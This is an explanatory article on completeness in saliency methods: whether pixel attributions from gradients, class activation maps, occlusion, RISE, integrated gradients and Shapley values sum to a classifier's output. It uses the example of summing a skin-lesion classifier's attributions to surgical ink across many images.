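# Completeness in saliency methods and the summing of attributions across images

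## What completeness requires of a saliency map

Saliency methods explain an image classifier's output by giving each pixel a number for its part in that output. People usually view these numbers as a heat map, one image at a time, and look for the bright regions, but some questions require arithmetic on the numbers. Suppose a dermatology clinic has run a skin-cancer classifier on several thousand photographs of lesions, and in some of them a surgeon had marked the skin with ink. The ink has no bearing on whether the lesion is malignant, but the classifier may have learned to use it as a cue, and somebody responsible for the system wants one number for how much it mattered. Pfau, Young and colleagues (2019) sought such a number in *Global Saliency* by aggregating saliency maps across a dataset.

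The obvious procedure is to add up the numbers on the inked pixels of each photograph and then combine the results across photographs. This makes sense only if the numbers share a unit and add up to a known total, like the items on a restaurant bill. A saliency map meets this requirement, called completeness, if its numbers add up to the classifier's output, or to the difference between that output and the output on some reference image.

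### The classifier, the map and the baseline

An image classifier is a function that takes in pixel values and returns a score for each class on a list, such as "benign" and "malignant". The last layer of the network produces one unbounded score per class, the logit $z_i$. A softmax step then turns the logits into probabilities,

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}},$$

which lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1. The probability of the predicted class is the classifier's confidence. Anyone who wants an explanation first has to pick a single number to explain, say the logit for "malignant" or the probability of "malignant". Write $f(x)$ for that number on the image $x$.

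The gradient of $f$ is the list of its derivatives, one per pixel, and each derivative is the rate at which $f$ changes as that pixel gets brighter. An attribution, $a_i(x)$, is the number that a saliency method assigns to pixel $i$ for its part in $f(x)$. The saliency map is the attributions of all the pixels of one image. (A colour photograph has three values per pixel. Adding the three attributions gives one number per pixel and leaves the total as it was.)

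Most complete methods also need a baseline, a reference image $x'$ to compare the input with. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, justify the baseline by noting that when people blame a cause for an outcome, they compare the outcome with what would have happened without the cause. A classifier can't take an image with a pixel missing, so the baseline represents absence. A black image is the common choice. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list several others, including the average of the data, images drawn from the training set and a blurred image.

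With these pieces, completeness is the equation

$$\sum_i a_i(x) = f(x) - f(x').$$

If the output on the baseline is zero, the completeness equation simplifies to $\sum_i a_i(x) = f(x)$, and one can read the map as dividing up the output itself. The completeness error is the difference between the actual sum of the attributions and the sum required for completeness.

The shorter form of completeness, in which the attributions sum to the score itself, applies when the baseline's score is near zero, and Sundararajan and colleagues recommend choosing such a baseline. A black image works for their object-recognition network, which spreads its probability over many classes. But the skin classifier has only two classes, "benign" and "malignant", whose probabilities must sum to 1 even on a black image, so at least one of them is 0.5 or more. The logits need not be zero there either. The longer form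 is therefore safer for the skin classifier, because it subtracts the baseline's score.

Ink is an example of an artefact, something in an image that is irrelevant to the task but may influence the model. The inked pixels form the artefact mask. The sum of the attributions inside the mask is the artefact sum, and dividing it by the sum of all the attributions in the image gives the artefact share. In a complete map, the artefact sum and the sum over the remaining pixels add up to $f(x) - f(x')$. Each attribution then has the unit of $f$, and a pixel with an attribution of −0.3 accounts for a fall of 0.3 in $f$. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) write in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that completeness "grounds the meaning of the magnitude and sign of attributions".

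### A model with three pixels

Take a linear model that computes the logit for "malignant" from three pixels, with brightness running from 0 (black) to 1 (white):

$$f(x) = 3x_1 + 2x_2 - 4x_3 + 0.9.$$

The image is $x = (0.6,\ 0.5,\ 0.2)$. The third pixel is dark because it has ink on it, and its weight is negative, so darkening it raises the score. The output is 1.8 + 1.0 − 0.8 + 0.9 = 2.9. For a linear model, the natural attribution is the weight times the pixel's difference from the baseline, $w_i(x_i - x'_i)$. The table compares this rule under two baselines, the bare gradient, and a version of the rule that spreads the constant term evenly over the pixels.

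| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 (ink) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3 | 2 | −4 | 1 |
| Black baseline | 1.8 | 1.0 | −0.8 | 2.0 |
| Mid-grey baseline (0.5) | 0.3 | 0 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Constant spread evenly | 2.1 | 1.3 | −0.5 | 2.9 |

The gradient's sum of 1 is unrelated to the output. With the black baseline, the attributions sum to 2.0, which is less than the output by the constant term, 0.9. The model also outputs 0.9 on a black image, so the constant cancels in $f(x) - f(x')$ and the map is exactly complete. Comparing the sum with $f(x)$ alone would wrongly give a completeness error of 0.9.

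The grey row is a problem for the clinic. The map is just as complete (the model outputs 1.4 on the grey image, and 2.9 − 1.4 = 1.5), but the inked pixel's attribution changes from −0.8 to +1.2, and the artefact share from −40% to 80%. Dark ink is a little brighter than black and much darker than grey. With a black baseline, dark ink therefore counts as nearly absent, which is the opposite of what someone asking about ink has in mind. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, advise users to choose the baseline by asking "what am I interested in measuring differences against?"

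The dependence on the baseline is no weaker in non-linear models. Sarpong and Commey give the example of the product $x_1 x_2$ at the point (1, 1). Integrated gradients, a method that accumulates gradients along a straight line from the baseline to the image, assigns half of the output to each input when the baseline is (0, 0), but all of it to the second input when the baseline is (1, 0).

### Where the requirement came from

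In 1953 Lloyd Shapley worked out how to divide the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players. One of his conditions, efficiency, is that the shares add up to what the whole group earns. Completeness is the same condition with pixels as the players and the classifier's output as the earnings. The game's empty coalition, which earns nothing, corresponds to a baseline with zero output.

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, applied a similar condition, called conservation, to image classifiers. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the output score back through the network, and the scores at each layer, down to the pixels, must sum to $f(x)$. The equation has no baseline because Bach and colleagues assume a classifier for which zero is the point of greatest uncertainty (for a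 probability, they subtract 0.5). They also recognized that the total does not determine how much each pixel receives. For example, dividing the output in proportion to the absolute size of each pixel's term gives 1.45, 0.81 and 0.64 in the three-pixel model. These also sum to 2.9, but no pixel can count against the prediction, which Bach and colleagues thought unrealistic for many problems. The last row of the table follows the rule they found more plausible.

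DeepLIFT, which compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a reference input, came next. The contributions to a neuron add up to the difference between the two activations, both for neurons inside the network and for the output. DeepLIFT's first write-up, *Not Just a Black Box* (2016), calls this property "summation to δ", and the 2017 paper by Shrikumar and colleagues renames it "summation-to-delta".

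The word "completeness" comes from the 2017 paper in which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced integrated gradients. They credit DeepLIFT and LRP with identifying the property as desirable, and treat it as a sanity check on a method's accounting. They argue that it matters most when people use the network's score as a number and not just to pick the top label, as with a model that estimates insurance premiums. The clinic's question about ink also uses the score as a number.

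In the same year Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, presented SHAP, which computes Shapley values for a model's inputs, and called their version local accuracy:

$$f(x) = \phi_0 + \sum_i \phi_i.$$

Here the $\phi_i$ are the attributions and $\phi_0$ is the base value, the model's average prediction over the data. The output is therefore compared with an average output rather than with the output on one chosen image. If the average photograph were mid-grey, the grey row of the table would be the SHAP values of the three-pixel model, with a base value of 1.4. Lundberg and Lee's printed formula for linear models sets $\phi_0$ to the constant term, which is right only if the inputs average zero. They also fitted DeepLIFT and LRP into the same equation. These methods divide the total by different rules, but the requirement on the sum is essentially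 the same.

### Logit or probability

Completeness does not specify what $f$ is. Sundararajan and colleagues define it as a probability, while Sarpong and Commey define it as a logit for classifiers with several classes. The equation holds either way, but the attributions can be very different.

One reason is that the softmax flattens out. Etmann, Schmidt and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Relevance Regularization*, who classified tumours from mass spectra, write out the two-class case:

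$$\nabla p_1 = p_1(1-p_1)\,(\nabla z_1 - \nabla z_2).$$

The factor in front is 0.25 at a probability of 0.5, about 0.01 at 0.99 and about 0.001 at 0.999. A method that uses the gradient at the image will therefore produce a faint map for a confident prediction and a strong one for an uncertain prediction, even if the logits respond to the pixels in the same way. Etmann and colleagues recommend logits for this reason.

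Methods that compare the image with a baseline look beyond the gradient at one point, so their attributions do not shrink in quite the same way, but they are still limited because a probability cannot rise by more than 1, however much evidence there is. Shrikumar and colleagues illustrate this with a sigmoid output (the two-class counterpart of softmax) whose logit is $x_1 + x_2$, with both inputs zero on the baseline. When $x_1 = 50$ and $x_2 = 0$, the output goes from 0.5 to almost exactly 1, and $x_1$ gets an attribution of 0.5. When both inputs are 100, the output still goes from 0.5 to almost exactly 1, and each input gets 0.25. The first input now contributes twice as much to the logit but gets half the attribution. This does no harm within one image, but in a sum over thousands of images the ink counts for less wherever the lesion was already obvious.

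The same change in log-odds (the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$) can change the probability by very different amounts. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) describes a case with two redundant cues, where removing one lowers the log-odds by 1.7, from 4.5 to 2.8, but lowers the probability by only 0.046, from 0.989 to 0.943. The same drop in log-odds from +0.85 to −0.85 would lower the probability from about 0.70 to 0.30, almost nine times as much.

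Logits are also a flawed target, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves every probability unchanged. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) points out that the added amount can be any function of the image. Two networks can therefore agree on every probability and have quite different logit gradients. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) shows that when an input moves all the logits at the same rate, the logit gradient can be arbitrarily large while the gradient of the probability is zero. If ink raised the logits for "benign" and "malignant" by 2 each, a complete map of the "malignant" logit could credit the ink with 2, even though the diagnosis would not change. The offset can be large in language models. According to *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026), the raw logit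 of the target word in GPT-2, a small model from 2019, is around −100, and since LRP scores sum to exactly the number they explain, they account for an arbitrary offset.

When the classifier has two classes, explaining the difference $z_1 - z_2$, which is the log-odds, avoids both problems. The log-odds do not flatten out, and anything added to both logits cancels. For more classes, Shrikumar and colleagues subtract from each pixel's attribution its average over all the classes, which also removes the shared part (with two classes, this amounts to explaining half the log-odds). Log-odds become extreme when a probability is close to zero, because its logarithm approaches minus infinity. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* clips the probabilities at 0.0001 to limit this.

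Papers differ on whether to explain the logit or the probability. *GAUGE* (2026) uses the logit of the predicted class, to avoid saturation. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) describes the choice as still debated and gives an example that favours probabilities, from Grad-CAM, a method that makes coarse heat maps from a network's late layers. In a picture of a cat and a boxer dog, the map for the "tiger cat" logit also highlights the dog, while the map for the probability does not. *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* (2025) likewise finds that explaining the softmax output helps to answer why the model chose one class over the others. When *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) replaced probabilities with logits in a variant of integrated gradients, its score on a test of pixel ranking got worse in all nine combinations of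 dataset and classifier. These results favour probabilities for locating the evidence within one picture, but they do not show whether an attribution of 0.2 means the same thing in two pictures. Saturation is a strong reason against using probabilities for that comparison.

For the clinic, log-odds are arguably the better unit for comparing the ink's influence across photographs. Probabilities are the right unit for measuring how much the ink changed the confidence a doctor sees on the screen. Totals in different units cannot be added together.

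### Other meanings of "complete"

Several papers on saliency use "completeness" in a different sense. In *New Definitions and Evaluations for Saliency Methods*, Gupta, Saunshi and colleagues (2022) take the term from logic, where a proof system is complete if it can prove every true statement. They keep the highest-ranked pixels of an image, turn the rest grey, and record the probability the network gives the label. They then average this probability over all possible numbers of kept pixels. The map's completeness is the ratio of that average to the probability on the full image, capped at 1. In one photograph, the network gave "desk" a probability of 0.67. Three maps reached averages of 0.65, 0.70 and 0.43, so their completeness scores were 0.97, 1 and 0.64. They pair completeness with soundness, which requires that the method not produce equally persuasive masks for labels the network rejects.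 The completeness score depends only on the ranking of the pixels, so multiplying a map by ten would leave the score unchanged but make the sum of the attributions ten times as large.

For Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Dual-Perspective Approach to Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods*, completeness is coverage: how well the map reveals all the features that are predictive. A map can have the right sum and fail at this. Sundararajan and colleagues themselves mention the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at the point (1, 3), with a baseline of zero. Integrated gradients assigns the whole output of 1 to the first input and nothing to the second, although the output would be zero without either. (In Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), *The Attribution Impossibility*, a "complete" ranking is simply one that puts all the features in order.)

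The definition closest to the one used here comes from *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2019), which counts a map as complete if some formula recovers the output from the map and the image together. A map that sums to the output qualifies, since addition is such a formula. The gradient does not qualify, because in the three-pixel model it is (3, 2, −4) whether the constant term is 0.9 or 50. In general, a map with one number per pixel has too few numbers to hold all the weights of a linear model and its constant. Srinivas and Fleuret proved that a complete map cannot, in general, also stay the same across a region where the model follows a single linear formula. In their example the output is $3x_1 + x_2$ whenever both inputs exceed 1, so the first input has three times the weight of the second throughout that region. But integrated gradients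 with a zero baseline gives attributions of 10 and 6 at the point (4, 4), and of 2.5 and 3.5 at (1.5, 1.5).

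## Why most saliency maps compare pixels only within one image

Early saliency methods were designed to find the important part of a picture, which only requires ranking the pixels. Multiplying all the attributions by ten, or adding five to each, doesn't change the ranking, so this goal didn't require the size of the attributions to correspond to the classifier's output. The clinic needs that correspondence to sum attributions over thousands of inked photographs. Whether it exists depends on each method's formula and on how people process the map before displaying it.

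### Gradients and SmoothGrad

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, set out to "rank the pixels" of an image by their influence on a class's logit. They started from a linear model, where the size of a weight shows how much its pixel matters. A deep network is not linear, but a linear function approximates it close to any given image, and the weights of that function are the derivatives of the logit. A colour pixel has three derivatives, one per channel $q$, and the map keeps the largest in absolute value:

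$$M_i = \max_{q}\left|\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_{i,q}}\right|.$$

The sum of the signed derivatives is the rate at which the logit rises when every pixel brightens equally. The sum of their absolute values is the fastest possible rise when each pixel moves the same tiny distance, up or down. Both sums describe how the logit would respond to changes in the image, and neither equals the image's logit. In the three-pixel model, the sums are 1 and 9 for every image, and the third pixel scores 4 whether or not there is ink on it.

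Simonyan and colleagues did not need to sum attributions to locate an object in an image. They treated pixels with saliency above the 95% quantile of that image's map as probable object and those below the 30% quantile as probable background, then used a colour-segmentation algorithm to label the rest.

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, call the gradient a local attribution and illustrate the term with an investment example. A model predicts someone's capital in ten years as 1.05 times a first investment plus 10 times a second. The investor has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, so the forecast is $115,000. The derivatives, 1.05 and 10, show where to put the next dollar, but not that most of the forecast comes from the first investment ($105,000 against $10,000). The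 clinic's question about ink is also about where an output comes from.

SmoothGrad, from Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, averages the gradient over $n$ copies of the image with random noise $\epsilon_j$ added:

$$M = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\nabla f(x+\epsilon_j).$$

A network's gradients can differ sharply between images that look identical to a person, which makes saliency maps speckled. Averaging the gradients over noisy copies of an image removes much of this speckle. Smilkov and colleagues got good maps with noise of 10–20% of the brightness range, and saw little change beyond 50 copies. Sarpong and Commey show that the average is exactly the gradient of a smoothed model, whose output is the original model's average output over noisy copies. The sum of an averaged map therefore has the same meaning as the sum of a plain gradient map, but for a slightly different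 model. If the noise scales with each image's brightness range, a low-contrast photograph gets less noise than a high-contrast one, so their maps are gradients of differently smoothed models.

The original version of SmoothGrad averages signed gradients over noisy copies of the image, while Sarpong and Commey's formula takes absolute values before averaging. If a pixel's derivative is +3 on one of two copies and −3 on the other, the pixel scores 0 in the original version and 3 in theirs, so the size of a SmoothGrad attribution depends on the implementation.

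### Class activation maps, an exception

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, introduced a map whose sum does have a fixed meaning, for networks with a particular ending. The last convolutional layer of such a network outputs a stack of feature maps. Each feature map is a coarse grid of activations $A_k(u)$ that record how strongly a learned pattern $k$ occurs in cell $u$. Global average pooling then reduces each grid to its mean over the $N$ cells, and one linear layer turns the means into logits:

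$$z_c = b_c + \sum_k w_k^c\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_u A_k(u).$$

Here $w_k^c$ is the weight of pattern $k$ for class $c$, and $b_c$ is the class's bias, a constant. Swapping the two sums gives

$$\sum_u M_c(u) = N\,(z_c - b_c), \qquad M_c(u) = \sum_k w_k^c A_k(u).$$

The class activation map $M_c$ sums to the number of cells, $N$, times the difference between the logit and the bias. Zhou and colleagues write the pooling as a sum and set the bias to zero because it had little or no effect on accuracy, so their map sums to the logit. *Staging Epileptogenesis with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) uses the mean, so the factor $N$ remains. This factor is the same for all images of one size, so it doesn't affect comparisons between them.

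The bias serves as the baseline's output here because it is the logit when every feature map is zero, though perhaps no photograph produces this. For the skin classifier, subtracting the "benign" map from the "malignant" map gives a map of the log-odds with the same property. The clinic could sum these maps across photographs, provided it uses the raw grid.

Researchers rarely compare saliency values across images. Zhou and colleagues enlarged the grid to the size of the image, kept the cells above 20% of that map's maximum, and drew a box around the largest connected region. Many later methods also set negative values to zero, which is called clipping. The table shows the effect of clipping and rescaling on three invented photographs. Each uses a grid of four cells, with ink in the first cell.

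| Photograph | Raw map | Sum | Logit minus bias | After clipping | After division by the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6, 2, −1, −3 | 4 | 1 | 6, 2, 0, 0 | 1, 0.33, 0, 0 |
| B | 6, 2, 0, 0 | 8 | 2 | 6, 2, 0, 0 | 1, 0.33, 0, 0 |
| C | 0.6, 0.2, −0.1, −0.3 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.6, 0.2, 0, 0 | 1, 0.33, 0, 0 |

Clipping discards the evidence against the class, so the sum of what remains can only overstate the total. It makes A and B identical, although B's logit is twice as far above the bias. Rescaling then makes C identical to the other two. The inked cell's share of the sum, originally 150% in A and C and 75% in B, becomes 75% in all three.

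Enlarging the map causes a different problem. When a 14 × 14 grid becomes a 224 × 224 image, each cell turns into 256 pixels and the sum grows about 256-fold. Dividing by 256 corrects this, though only approximately for some interpolation schemes, which give border cells less weight. But a pen line four pixels wide gets its attributions from cells sixteen pixels wide, and the skin beside it gets nearly the same ones, so the sum inside the artefact mask measures the area around the ink as well as the ink itself.

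### Grad-CAM and its relatives

Grad-CAM extends class activation maps to networks with other endings. In place of the linear layer's weights it uses the average gradient of the logit over each feature map:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_u \frac{\partial z_c}{\partial A_k(u)}, \qquad L(u) = \max\!\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k A_k(u)\Big).$$

If the network ends in average pooling and one linear layer, the gradient is $w_k^c/N$ in every cell. The sum inside the brackets is then the class activation map divided by $N$, and its cells add up to exactly $z_c - b_c$. The clipping in the published formula removes this property.

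On other networks, the Grad-CAM map doesn't sum to the logit even before clipping, because Grad-CAM averages the gradient over the cells. For example, if a single feature map has two cells with activations 4 and 0, and the final layer gives them weights 1 and −1, the logit is 4 but the average gradient is 0, so the Grad-CAM map is blank. A variant called HiResCAM multiplies gradient and activation cell by cell before adding over the feature maps. It returns 4 and 0, which sum to the logit. Sarpong and Commey list HiResCAM as complete at the layer it explains. This is correct, apart from the bias, when a single linear layer follows. When more layers follow, their biases and curved activation functions can produce a completeness error.

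Other variants change what the weights measure. Ablation-CAM switches off one feature map at a time and weights each map by the fractional drop in the class score, so the score's unit cancels out. Eigen-CAM takes its weights from the principal components of the feature maps and does not use the class score, so its sum could match a logit only by coincidence.

### Covering parts of the image

Occlusion needs no gradients. It covers a patch $p$ of the image, usually with grey, and records the change in the output:

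$$a_p = f(x) - f(x_{p\,\to\,\text{grey}}).$$

*A New Method to Visualize Deep Neural Networks* (2016) describes the original version of occlusion, by Zeiler and Fergus, as a map of the correct class's probability at each position of the patch. Each value in an occlusion map is either a model output or the difference between two outputs. A difference of 0.3 therefore means the same thing in any photograph, that covering that part of the image lowered the class's probability by 0.3.

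The sum over all patches has no such meaning. Suppose a surgeon has drawn two strokes of ink, and together they add 1 to the log-odds. If the classifier needs both strokes, covering either one removes the whole effect, and the two attributions sum to 2. If either stroke is enough, covering one changes nothing, and the attributions sum to 0. Ancona and colleagues prove that one-pixel occlusion gives the right sum for every set of pixels only if the model is linear. To measure how far real networks depart from this, they drew a hundred random sets of features for each set size, set those features to zero, and correlated the change in the output with the sum of the attributions, averaging over a thousand samples per dataset. In all the experiments, the correlation for occlusion fell as the sets grew, though on simple models it stayed fairly high for medium-sized sets.

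Patch size also affects the map. On one photograph that Ancona and colleagues tested, the map centred on the main subject only when the patches were large. Overlapping patches add a multiplier, because a patch sixteen pixels wide that moves in steps of four covers most pixels sixteen times.

RISE hides many random parts of the image at once, over thousands of masks. In the form that Sarpong and Commey give, the attribution of pixel $i$ is

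$$a_i = \frac{1}{p\,n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} f(x^{(j)})\,m_i^{(j)},$$

where $x^{(j)}$ is the image under mask $j$, $m_i^{(j)}$ is 1 if that mask leaves pixel $i$ visible and 0 if it doesn't, and $p$ is the chance of being visible. This is the average output over the masks that leave pixel $i$ visible.

In the three-pixel model, with hidden pixels black and $p$ at one half, RISE's attributions are 2.8, 2.4 and 1.5. They sum to 6.7, where completeness would require 2.0. The inked pixel gets +1.5 although it lowers the output by 0.8 compared with black. This happens because RISE would give a pixel with no influence 1.9, the average output over all masks, instead of zero. Subtracting 1.9 from each attribution leaves 0.9, 0.5 and −0.4, exactly half of the pixels' contributions, but only because the model is linear. In a full-size photograph, the sum is roughly the number of pixels times the average masked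 output. A sum over the inked pixels would mostly reflect how many there are and how high the classifier's score stays under masking.

Learned masks replace random masks with an optimised one. The method of Fong and Vedaldi, which Sarpong and Commey also cover, looks for the mask that does the most damage to the score at the least cost:

$$\min_{m}\ f(x_m) + \lambda\sum_i m_i + \mu\,\mathrm{TV}(m).$$

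Here $m_i$ runs from 0 (leave pixel $i$ unchanged) to 1 (replace it fully), $x_m$ is the altered image, and TV is a penalty for ragged masks. The attributions are the $m_i$, so they sum to the erased area, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty per unit of that area. Raising $\lambda$ therefore gives a smaller sum for the same classifier and photograph. In a later version, called extremal perturbations, the user fixes the area in advance. If the user picks a tenth of the image, the attributions sum to a tenth of the pixel count in every photograph, including those where the ink did not affect the classifier's output.

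### Scores with a free constant

With one recent method there is a proof that the sum is arbitrary. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, learn masks over the internal parts of a language model, such as attention heads and neurons. Each part $h$ has a score $s_h$. At every training step the algorithm draws a random budget $k$, the number of parts to keep, and computes the mask

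$$\alpha_h = \sigma(s_h + c_k), \qquad \text{with } c_k \text{ such that } \sum_h \alpha_h = k,$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Each part then runs as a blend of its normal computation, with weight $\alpha_h$, and the value it takes on a contrasting input. A loss measures how well the model keeps its original behaviour, and training adjusts the scores to reduce it.

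Adding 100 to every score leaves the masks unchanged. They must still sum to $k$, so $c_k$ falls by 100 and each $s_h + c_k$ stays the same. Scores of 2, 0 and −2 therefore produce the same masks as 102, 100 and 98, although the first set sums to 0 and the second to 300. The sum is, in the paper's words, "a free constant". If the scores start at zero, plain gradient descent keeps their sum at exactly 0 for any model and behaviour, because the adjustments at each step sum to zero.

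Arora and colleagues do not treat this as a flaw, because their aim is to rank the parts. Their method leads the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, a public test of how well methods locate the parts behind a behaviour, with an average score of 5.6 against 1.95 for the runner-up. The benchmark keeps the highest-scoring parts and checks what the model still does, so adding the same amount to every part's score would not change the result. They also cite a theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues showing that a method that is both complete and linear can fail to beat random guessing about how a model responds to local changes.

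### Scaling for display

Software has to fit each saliency map into a screen's fixed range of colours, and it usually does this by dividing the map by its own maximum. In the table of invented photographs, every attribution in A is ten times its counterpart in C, and so is the effect on the logit. After the division, both inked cells have the value 1 and appear in the same colour. A dermatologist comparing the two heat maps would conclude that the ink mattered equally in both.

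Researchers have good reasons to rescale. Smilkov and colleagues noticed that a few pixels have far larger gradients than the rest, and that a map can come out almost entirely black unless values are capped at about the 99th percentile. They also preferred absolute values for photographs of everyday objects, because a dark ball on a bright background and a bright ball on a dark one produce gradients of opposite sign. Researchers often use rescaled maps in further analysis. For example, *Does resistance to style-transfer equal Global Shape Bias?* (2023) rescales SmoothGrad maps to between 0 and 1 and applies a threshold to get a binary mask.

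Merging maps from different methods requires some rescaling too. Mahlau and Nolde (2022), in *Fidelity of Ensemble Aggregation for Saliency Map Explanations using Bayesian Optimization Techniques*, average the maps that several methods produce for the same image. RISE values lie between 0 and 1, SmoothGrad values are usually close to zero, and methods that multiply activations can return any positive number, so the last kind would swamp the others. They compare four remedies, each of which fixes some property of every map in advance:

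- Min-max scaling subtracts the minimum and divides by the range. It moves the zero point, so that in the raw map of photograph A an attribution of 0 would become 0.33.
- Z-scores subtract the mean and divide by the standard deviation, after which every map sums to 0.
- The $\ell_1$ version makes the absolute values sum to 1.
- The $\ell_2$ version makes the squares sum to 1.

All four are suited to merging maps of the same image. If the clinic applies them to maps of different photographs before adding the maps together, they erase the differences it wants to measure.

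In *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation* (2024), Tětková, Dreier and colleagues explained classifiers that detect damage in barley kernels. They saw that maps with very different magnitudes looked equally strong when plotted separately, so they propose dividing all the maps from a given method by the same number. They prefer the 99th percentile of the whole set to its maximum, because a single outlier can determine the maximum. With a common divisor of 6, the inked cells of A and C would show as 1 and 0.1.

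Dividing every map by the same number preserves the ratios between images and any meaning their sums had, but it can't make meaningless sums meaningful. Tětková and colleagues write that the magnitudes within one method "should be comparable across images", but they do not test this. The magnitudes are comparable for unclipped class activation maps, but two RISE maps on a common scale still have different zero points. The way of merging colour channels also matters. Taking the mean over three channels divides the sum by three in every image, while taking the maximum or the root mean square changes it by an amount that varies from pixel to pixel.

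In *From slides (through tiles) to pixels*, Bertolini, Le and colleagues (2023) used a classifier to look for dead tissue in slides of rat liver. The slides are so large that the software cuts them into tiles of 512 × 512 pixels and scores each tile separately. The researchers doubted whether comparing attributions from different tiles is "rigorously sound", so they replaced each attribution with its percentile rank within its tile. They argued that a feature may be decisive in one tile only because nothing more telling is present, and would count for less in a tile with more telling features. This objection concerns the model more than the units of the attributions. If a classifier's response to a feature depends on what else is in the image, a complete map will correctly give the same feature different attributions in different images.

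They also shifted the grid by a quarter of a tile, so that the same tissue appeared in two tiles, and compared the top tenth of pixels in each map where the tiles overlapped. The area that both maps marked was typically 40–50% of the area that at least one marked (about 5% would be expected for random maps), and agreement rose with the size of the overlap. These differences may not support the doubt, because the comparison used ranks. Even if the raw attributions on the shared tissue had been identical, strong evidence elsewhere in one tile would have lowered the shared pixels' ranks in that tile.

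## Integrated gradients and Shapley values

Integrated gradients and Shapley values both start from the baseline $x'$, turn it into the image $x$ step by step, and credit each change in the output to the pixels that were changed. Both methods are complete because these credits add up to $f(x) - f(x')$. Integrated gradients changes all the pixels together, a little at a time, while Shapley values come from switching the pixels one by one.

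### From the chain rule to completeness

The route that integrated gradients follows is the straight line $\gamma(\alpha) = x' + \alpha(x - x')$, with $\alpha$ running from 0 to 1. The attribution of pixel $i$ is

$$a_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \partial_i f(\gamma(\alpha))\,d\alpha,$$

where $\partial_i f$ is the derivative of $f$ with respect to pixel $i$. In words, the attribution is the change in the pixel's brightness times its average gradient along the line.

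Along this line the output depends on a single variable, $\alpha$, and the chain rule gives its slope:

$$\frac{d}{d\alpha} f(\gamma(\alpha)) = \sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\,\partial_i f(\gamma(\alpha)).$$

Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 turns the right side into the sum of the attributions. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the left side becomes $f(\gamma(1)) - f(\gamma(0)) = f(x) - f(x')$. The argument still holds if $f$ has kinks, as long as there are few enough of them. Sundararajan and colleagues note that networks built from the usual parts (ReLUs, sigmoids and pooling) meet this condition.

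"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" shows why the average gradient matters with a function of one input, $h(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1-x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and is flat after that. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so a gradient map would assign the input no attribution, even though the output is 1 higher than at $x = 0$. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline averages the gradient between 0 and 2. The gradient is 1 on the first half of that line and 0 on the second, so the average is 0.5, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1.

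The proof works for any smooth route between the same two images, so the straight line is not the only route that satisfies completeness. Economists had used the straight-line formula, which they call Aumann–Shapley, since the 1970s to divide the cost of a joint project. Sundararajan and colleagues also used completeness to add up the attributions of groups of inputs, which gives the same kind of figure as the clinic's artefact share. In a model that predicts whether a molecule acts on a given target, pairs of atoms joined by a bond accounted for 46% of one molecule's score and all other pairs for −3%.

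### Why Shapley values have the same total

To compute Shapley values, put the pixels in some order, start from the baseline, and switch each pixel in turn to its value in the photograph. Each pixel gets the change in output at its own switch. If $y_k$ is the image after $k$ switches, the credits add up to

$$\big(f(y_1) - f(y_0)\big) + \big(f(y_2) - f(y_1)\big) + \dots + \big(f(y_n) - f(y_{n-1})\big) = f(x) - f(x'),$$

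because every intermediate output appears once with a plus and once with a minus. A pixel's Shapley value is its average credit over all $n!$ orders. Every order has the same total, so the averages have it too. Murphy and Shrestha (2026), in *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation*, accordingly treat both methods as path methods, one continuous and one made of discrete steps.

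Integrated gradients and Shapley values can still divide the same total differently. In the earlier example of $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at (1, 3), integrated gradients gave all the credit to the first input. With Shapley values, whichever input switches last gets the whole credit of 1, so each input gets 0.5 when averaged over the two orders. Sundararajan and colleagues call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one result over the other.

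Computing all the orders is out of the question for photographs. An image of 100 × 100 pixels has 10,000 of them, and even a single order takes about 10,000 runs of the network. Users therefore sample, and the effect on the sum depends on what they sample:

- If they sample whole orders, the sum is exact even for one order, because the intermediate outputs cancel within each. A single order for $\min(x_1, x_2)$ gives (0, 1) or (1, 0). Both sum to 1, and neither is close to the Shapley values.
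- If they draw separate orders for each pixel, the cancellation fails. With one draw per input, the two credits in the example can sum to 0, 1 or 2.
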